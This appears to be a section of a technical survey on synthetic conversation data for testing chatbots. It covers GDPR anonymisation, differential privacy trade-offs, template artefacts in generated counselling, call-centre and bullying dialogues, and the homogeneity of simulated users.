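In Europe these risks also have legal consequences, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous data. The draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) treat data as anonymous if it does not relate to an identified or identifiable person. The Board adopted the draft on 7 July 2026 and, as Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) notes, took comments until 30 October.

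The draft follows EDPS v SRB, a September 2025 judgment of the EU Court of Justice, in treating whether data is personal as dependent on who holds it. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each could realistically do with it. A dialogue about a wholly invented customer should normally fall outside the GDPR, since it relates to no real person. A rewritten transcript may still be personal data for the shop, which has the original and can match the two. The same transcript may be anonymous for a university that receives only the rewritten version and has no realistic way to identify the customer.

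An organisation that passes transcripts to another company for rewriting has a further duty. William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* (2026) reads the judgment as requiring the organisation to tell people, when it collects their data, who will receive it, even if the recipient could not identify them. A shop that decides only later to send its old chats to a model provider may therefore fail to meet this duty, however well it removed the names.

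Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, match privacy attacks to the three risks that European guidance says anonymisation must address: singling out one person's record, linking records about the same person, and inferring something new about a person. They treat a successful attack as evidence that the corresponding risk remains, and use membership inference as the test for linking. They conclude that generating synthetic data does not remove these risks on its own. Yet about half of the leading vendors rely entirely on showing that their synthetic records are not too similar to the real ones. In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, by Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), a panel of 13 privacy experts advised against using such similarity measures alone. Both papers concern tables of data, but the gap between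 shared words and shared meaning in Xin and colleagues' results suggests that similarity is at least as poor a guide for text.

### Differential privacy

Ganev and De Cristofaro favour differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a procedure releases. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a certain person's data and the other does not. A randomised procedure A satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible outputs,

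P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give stronger protection, and δ (delta) allows for a tiny chance of failure. The inequality must hold with D and D′ in either order, so a person's data can't raise or lower a probability by much.

Suppose ε is 1 and δ is small enough to ignore. Since e¹ is about 2.7, including one customer's conversation in the data can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. If the released dialogues had a 1% chance of mentioning a customer in a certain village with a leaking kettle, adding the real customer's conversation could raise that to at most 2.7%. An attacker who started with even odds that her conversation was in the data could become at most 73% sure. With ε at 3, the factor is about 20 and the attacker could become at most 95% sure.

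The strength of the guarantee depends on what it counts as one person's data, and many methods protect one text at a time. If a customer has ten conversations in the logs and each has an ε of 1, the limit for all ten together is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is so high that it offers almost no protection. Protecting all of a customer's conversations together requires knowing which ones are theirs, and in a collection like WildChat nobody knows this for certain.

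One way to generate text under differential privacy is to apply it during fine-tuning. At each training step, the program calculates how each private text would change the model, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise to the total. The finished model can write any number of dialogues without weakening the privacy guarantee.

The other approach leaves the model unchanged and limits the influence of the private texts during generation. In private evolution, a model writes many candidate texts, the private texts "vote" for the candidates most like them, and the program adds noise to the vote counts. The winners serve as the basis for the next round. Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, apply the limit to every token instead. A language model chooses each token by giving a score to every possible continuation. Their method calculates these scores once without any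 private text (φ_pub) and once with each of B private texts (φ_i), and combines them as

φ̄ = φ_pub + (1/B) · Σ clip_C(φ_i − φ_pub)

The clip function limits every difference to at most C. With ten private texts and C set to 1, removing one of them can change a score by at most 0.1. The program then picks the next token at random, using the combined scores. Every token uses up some of the privacy allowance, so long conversations are harder to protect. This method takes up to eight times as much computation as ordinary generation, compared with 100 times or more for an earlier method.

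Both approaches reduce quality. In *Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2025) generated synthetic abstracts of medical papers, trained a small model on them, and tested how often it correctly predicted the next word of real abstracts.

| Generator | No limit | ε = 4 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned | 39.6% | 37.7% | 36.8% |
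| GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned | 38.1% | 35.0% | 26.8% |
| Tan and colleagues' small generator, fine-tuned | 41.5% | 35.9% | 34.5% |
| GPT-3.5 with private evolution | 30.4% | 30.3% | 30.1% |

The largest fine-tuned model lost less than three percentage points at the strictest setting, while GPT-2 Small lost more than eleven. Private evolution lost almost nothing, but it also gains less from the private texts, because it uses them only to choose among texts the model would have written anyway.

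Xin and colleagues found much heavier losses with a fine-tuned GPT-2. GPT-4o rated the coherence of its synthetic WildChat texts at 3.28 out of 5 without differential privacy and 1.63 with ε = 3. One patient description written at that setting contradicts itself by reporting that an examination found no abnormalities and then listing several. The descriptions were so poor that a model answered the exam questions slightly better without them. A chatbot's failure on an incoherent conversation is weak evidence of how it would treat a real customer, though a larger generator would probably do better.

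The same experiments show how hard ε is to interpret. At ε = 1,024, the inequality allows a probability to grow by a factor of about 10⁴⁴⁴, so it guarantees nothing. Yet the attack recovered only 10% of the information about the exam patients, down from 48% without differential privacy. The noise and the caps gave more protection in practice than the formula guarantees, although the text had also become much less coherent, and incoherent text contains little information to recover. Pilgram and colleagues' panel agreed that ε is not an adequate measure of risk unless it is close to 0, and that developers should test differentially private data with the same attacks as any other synthetic data.

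### Rare conversations

The more serious problem for testing is that differential privacy makes the output insensitive to any one person, and the conversations that matter most for safety may come from very few people. Suppose three of the shop's 25,000 customers, while asking for a refund, mention that a child has drunk descaling fluid from the kettle. The chatbot should stop discussing the refund and tell them to get medical help. Nobody at the shop thought of this case, so it appears only in the logs.

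Suppose also that a generator trained without these three conversations would produce a similar one once in a million dialogues. With ε at 1 for each conversation, including all three can multiply that rate by at most e³, or about 20, to one in 50,000. The rate in the real logs is about one in 8,300. A test set of 1,000 generated dialogues would almost certainly not contain the case. If 50 customers had reported electric shocks, the factor would be e⁵⁰, which is too large to restrict how often the generator could reproduce the problem.

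The noise can distort common topics as well. Xin and colleagues compared the mix of topics in their synthetic WildChat texts with the original mix, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no closer than giving every topic an equal share. The score was 0.63 without differential privacy, 0.06 with ε at 64, and −0.46 with ε at 3. Anyone who used the last set to estimate how often a chatbot fails would test it on the wrong mix of requests.

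Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* that differential privacy alone does not stop a generator from writing something close to a rare private text, for instance because the model would have written it anyway. They therefore add a rule that keeps the output away from any text with too few similar ones in the data. This sensibly protects the parent who wrote about the descaling fluid, but by design it also removes the case the tester needs.

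Abandoning differential privacy would not fully solve the problem. Meeus and colleagues found that, even without added noise, the most unusual canaries left the faintest traces in the synthetic text. The model had memorised them well, but ordinary prompts lead a model to write ordinary text. The most practical arrangement may be one that Chim and colleagues describe for other language tools, in which outsiders develop a tool on synthetic data and the owner of the real data then runs it on the originals. For a chatbot test, the shop could replay the three conversations on its own machines without releasing them.

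### Invented chats with known answers

Synthetic dialogues can also help researchers study privacy. To measure how much a company could learn about someone from one conversation, researchers need to know the truth about that person, and asking real patients for it would create the privacy risk they are studying. Wang and colleagues avoided this by having models write the conversations. They drew 240 profiles from a US government health survey, 80 for each of three levels of psychological distress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user, with instructions to treat personal information as private, and GPT-5.4 played a chatbot that could not see the profile. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript and gave up to three guesses for any of 21 attributes it found evidence about.

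The model's first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its guesses was right 94.3% of the time. The second figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because the distress scale had only three levels and three guesses could cover them all. Overall, a single conversation revealed 33% of the profile when only the first guess counted and 41% when all guesses did. All but one of the 240 conversations revealed at least one sensitive fact about the user's mental health.

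To see whether real people reveal as much, Wang and colleagues compared the chats with HOPE, a set of real counselling transcripts. The totals were almost identical, at 9.03 attributes per invented chat and 9.11 per real session, but the attributes differed. The level of depression came up more often in the invented chats (86%, against 27% of the real sessions), while the speaker's sex (25% against 86%) and age (47% against 88%) were apparent less often. Wang and colleagues think the role-play instructions probably caused the extra clinical detail, since a model told to play a distressed person concentrates on the distress. Some of the difference may also come from comparing chatbot conversations with sessions led by a human counsellor.

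The study therefore probably overstates how much people reveal about their mental health and understates how much they reveal about who they are. The second error matters more for re-identification, because details such as age, sex and family circumstances help a stranger match a transcript to a person. It also matters for testing chatbots. None of the 240 invented chats indicated whether the user was pregnant, compared with 28% of the real sessions, so they could not be used to test whether a chatbot notices a pregnancy before it discusses medication.

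## Traces of the instructions in generated conversations

The extra clinical detail in the invented mental health chats was probably a template artefact, a regularity that comes from the generating instructions and not from how people talk. Such artefacts typically arise when a prompt names a plan, an ending or a list of facts, and the model follows it predictably. In the refund test, the prompt tells the model to have the customer mention the leak only if asked. A model can follow this so closely that all 200 simulated customers wait for the chatbot to ask what is wrong and then report the leak in their next message. Some real customers would complain about the leak straight away, while others would answer "it's just no good" and need a second question.

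The instructions behind published counselling datasets are often much more detailed. For CACTUS, an English set of therapy dialogues, GPT-3.5 wrote a treatment plan leading from a patient's negative thought to a healthier one chosen in advance, and GPT-4o then wrote both sides of the session. In SimPsyDial, a Chinese set in which two GPT-4 agents talk to each other, the patient always opens with "Hello", and towards the end the counsellor must ask the patient to sum up what has improved. GPT-5 wrote PsychEval from Chinese case reports, with instructions that every patient resist at least once and drift off topic once or twice, and that every session end with a summary and homework.

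Some regularities come from the model rather than its instructions, and changing the prompt and the model separately can distinguish the two. Gong and colleagues tested this on crisis chats, each written in one pass by a single model. Asking for longer conversations or naming a specific disorder hardly affected how much the patient's distress fell. Changing the model had the largest effect, and patients in GPT-4o's chats improved about twice as much as those in the other models' chats.

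### Ten counselling datasets

These crisis chats are part of the broadest study of such artefacts so far, the comparison of ten counselling datasets in which the team traced patients' distress. Its main human reference is ESConv, which contains 1,300 text chats between people with a personal problem and crowd workers trained to support them. AnnoMI and PsyDial are semi-real. The seven synthetic sets are CACTUS, SimPsyDial, PsychEval, PsyChain (written by a chain of cooperating agents) and three that the team generated. One of those three, from the team's early runs, mixes single-prompt and two-prompt dialogues. The researchers analyzed the two kinds separately, so the results list eight synthetic sets.

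A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, labelled each message with one of 38 emotions and each counsellor's turn with one of eight strategies, such as asking a question or making a suggestion. Every emotion has a fixed distress score between 0 and 1. The sentiment change rate is the share of consecutive pairs of patient messages in which the mood switches between positive, neutral and negative. The onset of recovery is the point at which the patient first sends a message with a distress score of 0.33 or less, in practice one expressing something like hope or gratitude. An onset of 0.56 is a little past the middle of the conversation. The last two columns below measure how much information a counsellor's turn gives about the patient's next state.

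| Dataset | Ends positively | Sentiment change rate | Two commonest strategies | Strategy link (bits) | Emotion link (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv (human) | 67.3% | 0.386 | 44% | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| AnnoMI (performed) | 27.7% | 0.407 | 62% | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| PsyDial (real counsellor turns) | 56.9% | 0.335 | 53% | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| CACTUS | 78.2% | 0.211 | 59% | 0.040 | 0.009 |
| SimPsyDial | 84.2% | 0.330 | 67% | 0.016 | 0.004 |
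| PsychEval | 48.0% | 0.508 | 94% | 0.034 | 0.008 |
| PsyChain | 88.2% | 0.220 | 71% | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Early runs, single prompt | 48.3% | 0.135 | 62% | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Early runs, two prompts | 7.2% | 0.064 | 78% | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Later runs, single prompt | 60.8% | 0.242 | 68% | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Later runs, two prompts | 19.5% | 0.121 | 86% | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Between 7.2% and 88.2% of the synthetic conversations end positively, depending on the set, compared with 67.3% of the human ones. Much of this spread matches the instructions. SimPsyDial's counsellors ask for a list of improvements, and 84.2% of its patients finish in a good mood. In the team's own two-prompt dialogues, the patient had to doubt any suggestion and "stay with the emotion", and few patients recovered. In 57% of the early two-prompt runs, the patient's mood never changed. The 7.2% is partly a technical accident,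 because the two agents often continued past a natural ending until the program cut them off, so the last message wasn't a real ending.

PsychEval's patients have the most changeable moods of all, more changeable than real people's, and its prompt specified emotions that don't follow a straight line. Yet only 48% of its sessions end positively. The researchers' own single-prompt instructions divided the conversation by message number, with exploration up to message 60 and a gradual close from message 61. In the resulting dialogues, the improvement was concentrated near the end.

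Synthetic counsellors also rely more heavily on a few strategies. In ESConv, no strategy exceeds 24% of the supporters' turns, whereas in every synthetic set the two most common strategies make up most of the counsellors' turns. In PsychEval, whose prompt recommends frequent Socratic questioning, questions and suggestions make up 94%. In the team's own sets, which shared an instruction to validate the patient's feelings, affirmation is the most common strategy, at 44% to 50%. Supporters in ESConv talk about themselves in 12% of their turns, but synthetic counsellors almost never do, and the team's two-prompt instructions forbade it.

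### Whether the patient responds to the counsellor

A patient who recovers at a realistic pace may still be following a timetable. To find out whether the counsellor makes any difference, Gong and colleagues looked at a patient's message, the counsellor's reply and the patient's next message. They then calculated the conditional mutual information:

I = Σ p(y, c, y′) · log₂ [ p(y′ | y, c) / p(y′ | y) ]

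Here y is the patient's current distress (low, medium or high), y′ is the distress in the next message, and c is the counsellor's strategy or emotion. The fraction compares a prediction of the patient's next distress level that uses the counsellor's turn with one that ignores it. If the two predictions are always the same, the logarithm is zero and so is the result.

Suppose a counsellor makes suggestions and asks questions equally often, and distress falls after 40% of the suggestions but only 20% of the questions. The counsellor's choice then carries about 0.035 bits of information about whether distress falls, close to the 0.039 in ESConv. If distress fell after 33% of suggestions and 27% of questions, the choice would carry 0.003 bits, as in the early two-prompt runs. The strategy therefore predicts what the patient feels next only weakly in the human chats, and hardly at all in several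 synthetic sets.

Two speakers who follow the same timetable can seem to respond to each other. If the counsellor always turns to suggestions late in the session and the patient always cheers up late in the session, the suggestions will appear to work. To remove this effect, the researchers shuffled the counsellors' turns among moments in the same fifth of the conversation when patients were equally distressed. They then recalculated the measure and subtracted the average shuffled result from the original. The figures in the table include this correction.

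By this measure, the emotional link between counsellor and patient is weaker than in ESConv in all eight synthetic sets, and the strategy link is weaker in six. In the other two, CACTUS and PsychEval, the same model wrote both sides from a plan. Gong and colleagues suspect that this joint authorship produces the strategy link, since a writer who has planned a breakthrough can put the right suggestion just before it. PsyDial's emotional link is as strong as the human one, but GPT-4o rewrote its patients' turns with the counsellor's later turns in view, and another editing step then fitted the counsellor's wording to the new patient. A strong link therefore doesn't prove that one speaker reacted to the other.

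Bedrick and colleagues expect a conversation "screenwritten" by one author to be less representative than one that several people act out. They had human writers in mind, however, and giving each role to a separate model brought no such benefit here. The team's two-prompt sets have some of the weakest links in the table. In some of those dialogues, the patient drifted into the counsellor's role after several turns.

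### Asking for more natural behaviour

The researchers tested whether better instructions would fix the weaknesses that the original ones may have caused. For each weakness, they had GPT-4o write 100 dialogues with the original single prompt and 100 with a passage added to it. In one addition, they told the model that the patient should not recover just because the conversation was nearly over. In others, they asked for a wider mix of strategies, or had the patient react to how well the counsellor's last message fitted the current concern. They later repeated the test with three newer models. Each arrow in the table runs from the result with the original prompt to the result with the relevant addition.

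| Measure | Human (ESConv) | GPT-4o | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset of recovery | 0.56 | 0.26 → 0.38 | 0.59 → 0.43 | 0.42 → 0.44 | 0.52 → 0.49 |
| Share of improvement in the last fifth | 0.50 | 0.38 → 0.46 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 0.64 → 0.51 | 0.62 → 0.52 |
| Later messages that stay recovered | 53% | 41% → 46% | 17% → 20% | 20% → 28% | 24% → 27% |
| Strategy link (bits) | 0.039 | 0.007 → 0.013 | 0.010 → 0.009 | 0.009 → 0.012 | 0.011 → 0.008 |
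| Emotion link (bits) | 0.019 | 0.001 → 0.002 | 0.001 → 0.002 | 0.005 → 0.002 | 0.009 → 0.008 |

With GPT-4o, recovery began later and lasted longer, which was closer to the human pattern. Positive endings rose from 53% to 58%, but with 100 dialogues in each group, a difference of up to about 14 points could be due to chance. Distress still fell by an average of only 0.009 after a counsellor's turn, compared with 0.041 in the human chats. The two most common strategies still made up 79% of turns, despite the instruction in the prompt to use a variety.

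The newer models had the same limitation. None of them closed even 15% of the gap to the human chats in either link or in the relief after each turn. The improvement in timing was also less consistent than the GPT-4o results suggest. In all four models, the share of improvement in the last fifth of the conversation moved towards the human value, but in two of the newer ones the onset of recovery moved away from it. GPT-6.1 Sol's onset was 0.59 before the instructions were added, close to the human value, and 0.43 afterwards. The newer models were also no more lifelike than GPT-4o before the instructions were added, and their patients relapsed after a first hopeful message much more often.

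The trial was a hard test for the added instructions. The prompts that asked the patient to react to each message also kept the original schedule of numbered stages, so the model had to follow both. One model also wrote the whole conversation in a single pass. The researchers did not test the added instructions with two separate agents or with a live simulated user, setups in which the patient would receive messages written by another system.

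### Problems with the comparison

All of these results depend on emotion labels from a language model. Gong and colleagues checked the labels only against those of two other models, on 705 patient messages from ESConv. The models chose the same emotion for 65% to 70% of the messages, and their distress scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.85. However, models can share mistakes, and the check included no synthetic dialogues and none of the Chinese ones, which another model had translated into English. Random labelling errors probably don't explain the weak links, because they would also weaken the links in real conversations. Systematic errors could distort the results more. If synthetic patients name their feelings and real ones only hint at them, the labelling model may record more neutral moods in the human chats and therefore more changes of mood.

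An earlier study by the same team, *EMPATH* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), includes an example of such mistakes. The team analyzed 2,478 real conversations about grief between volunteers at Crisis Text Line, a US charity, and texters who identified as Black. To protect the data, they used a small model on their own machines, and they compared its labels with annotations by social work researchers. When one texter wrote about feeling alone, with only a son who understood, the model labelled the message "hopeful", apparently because it mentioned understanding.

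Choosing ESConv as the human reference matters even more, because its supporters are peers, who may chat and talk about their own lives, whereas professional counsellors are trained not to. The crisis-line volunteers talked about themselves in only 0.6% of their turns, and their two most common strategies made up 62%, a larger share than in CACTUS and about the same as in the team's early single-prompt runs. Compared with these volunteers, only the more extreme synthetic counsellors look repetitive.

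AnnoMI raises a similar doubt about the links. Its performed sessions use motivational interviewing, a method for helping people change habits such as drinking. Only 28% end positively, and the emotional link is 0.011 bits, barely above the 0.009 in CACTUS. Its strategy link is weaker than that of four synthetic sets. Some of the difference between ESConv and the synthetic sets may therefore come from comparing peer support with therapy, or sincere conversations with performed ones. The study has no recordings of ordinary therapy that could settle this.

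Other comparisons still find a gap. In the crisis-line study, Gong and colleagues generated chats with three models and found that 10.3% of steps from a negative message led directly to a positive one, compared with 14.9% among real texters. The difference is small and, as the team acknowledges, depends on the mix of topics and on when the conversations stop, but it doesn't depend on peer supporters.

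In *Feel the Difference?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 76 real cognitive behavioural therapy sessions from public video sites into a dataset called RealCBT. With real therapy as the reference, they compared 58 of these sessions with CACTUS dialogues about the same kinds of problem. They measured emotion with a published word list instead of a model's labels. The list rates how pleasant, intense and dominant each word is, and they averaged the ratings over a moving window of ten words. They repeated the comparison with ten separate samples from CACTUS.

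The real sessions varied much more in intensity. The rise and fall of pleasant words was also slightly more similar among synthetic clients, with an average correlation of 0.215, compared with 0.015 among real clients. Some similarity would be expected if every session leads from a negative thought to a healthier one, but 0.215 is a weak correlation, and the researchers do not see a strong pattern in it.

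Some RealCBT sessions may be demonstrations, because the researchers judged whether a video was genuine from its label and from details such as the channel's owner and the number of views. The real sessions were spoken and the synthetic ones written, which could affect word choice. A word list also scores "not happy" as partly pleasant. Still, these errors are quite different from those of a labelling model, and the study again found the synthetic conversations fluent but emotionally flatter than real ones.

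### Customer calls and bullying chats

In *Why Synthetic Isn't Real Yet*, Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2025) looked for artefacts in call-centre conversations, which, unlike counselling, don't usually have an emotional recovery to script. They gave GPT-4.1-mini summaries, lists of topics and quality-control forms from real calls and had it write new transcripts, using five methods in four languages. Another model rated the transcripts on 17 measures, and its ratings agreed substantially with those of two human annotators.

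| | Real calls | Generated calls |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with positive sentiment | 5–6% | 15–25% |
| Turns in formal language | 15–20% | 40–50% |
| Turns with interruptions, false starts and similar | 15–30% | 1–6% |
| Calls with a very orderly flow | 50–60% | nearly 90% |

Real agents neither offered a solution nor explained a procedure in about 40% of their turns, often because they were listening. The generated agents did one or the other in most of their turns.

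The orderly flow appears to be an artefact of the template. In English, the simplest method followed the supplied list of topics most closely (0.86 out of 1) and had the least realistic flow, while the method that followed the list least (0.66) had the most realistic flow. The other three fell in between. The French results were in the same order except for one method. Five methods are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern is plausible because real callers interrupt, go back and change the subject, and a model that covers each topic once and in order leaves all of that out.

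The agents' overeagerness probably has a different cause. When Devanathan and colleagues removed the summaries, topics and forms one after another, the agents' helpfulness still differed from that of real agents in every version. Larger models did no better. The overeagerness seems to come from the models themselves, which are trained to be helpful, and a better list of topics would not change it.

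Cyberbullying chats give a rare chance to compare people and models given similar instructions. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) compares ten group chats in which teenagers played a victim, bullies and supporters of each side with 120 chats that GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Grok-2 wrote from the same four scenarios. The models reproduced each role's share of the messages very closely but were much less accurate about what the people in those roles did.

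| Messages by the victim's supporters | Teenagers | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Grok-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defending or apologising | 25% | 71% | 81% | 99% |
| Joking | 5.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |

The teenagers had role labels too, so the label alone doesn't explain the difference. Teenagers told to support the victim also accused the bullies, gave orders and made jokes, while Grok-2's supporters did almost nothing but defend. The human data come from only ten chats, and two of the four scenarios account for three quarters of the messages. Teenagers who know they are acting may also joke more than they would in a real conflict, but the difference between 25% and 99% is too large for that to explain.

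Across these fields, generated speakers keep to their assigned function, such as affirming, solving the problem or defending the victim, and leave out much of the joking, listening and small talk. Generated conversations also get overall proportions right more easily than the order and timing of events. Devanathan and colleagues found that several methods matched how customers' moods developed over a whole call, but none matched the mood of individual turns.

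Errors in tone vary between datasets. Generated callers and agents were too positive, but synthetic patients could be too hopeful or stuck in despair, depending on the prompt. In the bullying chats, Kazemi and colleagues found that GPT-4o toned down the abuse and Grok-2 exaggerated it. Other faults are specific to one field. The lack of hesitations and speech-recognition errors matters for transcribed phone calls but not for typed chats, and refund requests have no obvious equivalent to the onset of a patient's recovery.

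### How a script distorts a score

An artefact is harmless if it doesn't affect what the test measures. Bedrick and colleagues make this point about clinical dialogues, where an unnatural exchange may be good enough if only its medical content matters. Similarly, a program that extracts the purchase date from a refund chat can be tested on generated chats even if the customers in them never interrupt.

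The danger is that a system can score well by exploiting the script. Suppose a clinic wants a program that reads counselling transcripts and reports whether the patient ended in a better mood. A program that always answers yes would be right 88% of the time on PsyChain, and one that always answers no would be right 93% of the time on the early two-prompt runs. On the human chats, the better of these two programs would be right only 67% of the time. A more sophisticated program could exploit the script less visibly, for instance by treating any message near the end as hopeful.

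A chatbot that talks to simulated patients can benefit in the same way. A careless chatbot gets nearly as much credit as a good one if the patients recover on schedule whatever it writes, and both fail if the patients are instructed to stay in distress. Either way, the test results make it hard to tell the two chatbots apart, and their ranking may depend on small chance differences. Checking that a realistic share of conversations end well would not reveal the problem, nor would asking human readers whether each conversation is believable.

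Scripts can also favour one chatbot design over another. If a refund chatbot asks fixed questions about the date, the fault and the preferred remedy, and the simulated customer's prompt lists those facts in the same order, the conversation will go smoothly. A real customer may answer the second question first, ask about the warranty, and then mention that a toaster from the same order is also broken. A more flexible chatbot would handle this better, but the scripted test doesn't measure that advantage.

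In the call-centre study, Devanathan and colleagues measured how much worse prompts perform when they are chosen with generated transcripts instead of real ones. They used an automatic tool to find the best prompt for answering yes-or-no questions about calls, such as whether the agent had checked the customer's name. The tool ran once on real transcripts and once on each kind of generated transcript, with the same questions and answers. They then scored the chosen prompts on real calls, using a scale that weights yes and no answers equally and where 1 is perfect. Averaged over four models, the prompts chosen with real transcripts scored 0.664, and those chosen with the best generated transcripts scored 0.598. Artefacts may not account for the whole difference, because the generated transcripts sometimes lacked events recorded on the quality form, which made some of the supplied answers wrong.

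A tester can check for the crudest scripts by running a chatbot that ignores the user and always replies "I see, tell me more." If simulated patients recover about as often with this chatbot as with the real system, their recovery comes from the prompt. This test would not expose the customer who reveals the leak when asked what is wrong, because the chatbot never asks. For that, the tester has to vary the instructions, so that some customers mention the leak at once and others need to be asked twice, and then check whether the ranking of the chatbots changes.

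## How alike generated conversations are

Synthetic patients may recover on schedule because the prompt says so, but language models also repeat themselves without a detailed script. They tend to write about the same few people, in the same phrases and with the same sequence of events. The resulting dialogues are homogeneous, meaning that they resemble one another more than real conversations do. If a refund chatbot is tested on 1,000 homogeneous dialogues, passing them all may show little more than passing one.

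### Repetition within and between models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models repeat themselves. Each of 25 models answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. The requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", were based on real ones from WildChat. The researchers used another program to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. Answers paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

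The random pairs exaggerate the contrast because they usually answer different requests. Fifty people asked to describe a phone case would all write about a phone case, and without human answers to compare, nobody can say how much of the 0.8 is similarity beyond what people would show. Individual examples are more convincing. The 1,250 metaphors about time fell into two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

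Different models also gave similar answers, with an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. Having several models write the test dialogues would therefore do less to make them varied. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share training data or have been trained on one another's output, but the companies publish too little about their training to settle the question.

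These were single replies rather than dialogues, as were the stories in a more striking study. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four models write 20,000 stories from five short prompts such as "Tell me a story". At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Half contained a lighthouse, and a quarter had a character called Elias, a name about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in contemporary novels. The prompts gave almost no direction, so these figures probably overstate the repetition in a well-specified test. But a tester who asks a model to invent 200 customers is also asking for fictional people, and may get the same few repeatedly.

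### Simulated users who write alike

In *Real or Robotic?* (2026), Ivey, Kumar and colleagues made the largest comparison of simulated and real users' messages. They gave a model the first user message from a WildChat conversation and the chatbot's reply, then asked it to write the user's next message or indicate that the user would stop there. In the first experiment, they tested nine models on 2,000 English conversations with 46 different prompts and compared the resulting 828,000 or so attempts with what the real users had done.

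The researchers compared the messages on 21 measures of wording, grammar, meaning and style. For most measures, they calculated a correlation, which shows whether the simulated users differ from one another in the way that real users do. The correlation for length, for example, is high if a model writes longer messages for the people who really wrote longer ones, even if all its messages are too long.

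Nobody can predict a stranger's next message exactly, so 12 members of the research team did the same task as a baseline. The table shows some of the correlations from the first version of the study (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2024).

| Property of the message | Nine models | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.08 to 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.13 to 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Politeness | 0.10 to 0.17 | 0.19 |
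| Use of capital letters | 0.06 to 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Distance between related words in a sentence | 0.05 to 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Type of request | 0.26 to 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Meaning (embedding) | 0.13 to 0.15 | −0.01 |

All the models agreed only weakly with the real users, but on average the human annotators did no better in wording, meaning or style, and were clearly better only in grammar. The annotators' results are less certain because they come from just 293 messages. Much of the low agreement comes from the difficulty of guessing what a stranger will ask next, so it is weak evidence that models write unlike people.

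The models were worse at predicting when a user would stop. About 62% of the real users left after the first reply, while the models ended the conversation in only 1% to 13% of cases. Ivey and colleagues scored this with F1, which combines the share of predicted endings that were right with the share of real endings that were predicted. The models scored 0.02 to 0.21, the annotators 0.60 and a coin toss 0.55. Even the annotators did worse than a rule that always predicted an ending, which would have scored about 0.77. If simulated customers hardly ever leave, a refund test will miss the customer who gives up after one unhelpful answer.

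Changing the prompt made more difference than changing the model. The best prompt told the model to pretend to be a person using ChatGPT and to be brief and casual, while the worst was a long text about playing a character with real emotions. The correlation for length was 0.21 with the best prompt and 0.02 with the worst, but the best prompt was no better at ending conversations. Showing the model more of the user's earlier messages, up to the eleventh turn, didn't help either. Results were similar in Chinese and Russian, and two newer commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did about as well as the others. The study included no models from the second half of 2026.

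The best evidence of homogeneity comes from the last experiment, which used 100,000 English conversations. Ivey and colleagues could compare what the person and the model wrote only in the 36,278 conversations that contained another message from the user. They looked for features of the user's first message that predicted a close match later. Polite and longer messages predicted a closer match, while spelling mistakes and abusive language predicted a poorer one. The models' own messages were usually polite, long and correctly spelled, and varied little between conversations, so simulation worked best for people who already write like a model. It also worked better for stories than for programming. All the features in the analysis together explained only about 12% of the variation in similarity, so they are weak predictors for any single conversation.

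The customer who types "kettle broke want money back" is one of the hardest for the refund shop to simulate. If the chatbot handles polite, complete sentences well but misreads messages like this one, it will score too high on a generated test.

Simulated users also behave alike. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulated users with real ones in coding and writing tasks and reports a large gap. The simulated users lack some behaviours of real users and show others that real users don't. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (October 2026) treats such homogenization as a documented problem. In customer service, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes simulated customers as wordy and uniformly polite.

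### Why models prefer typical text

The leading explanation for this repetition is that the last stages of training reward typical text. After a model has learned to predict text from a huge collection of documents, developers have people compare its answers and train it to give the kind they prefer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that these people tend to favour familiar text over novel alternatives, a tendency called typicality bias. As a result, the model concentrates its probability on a few forms.

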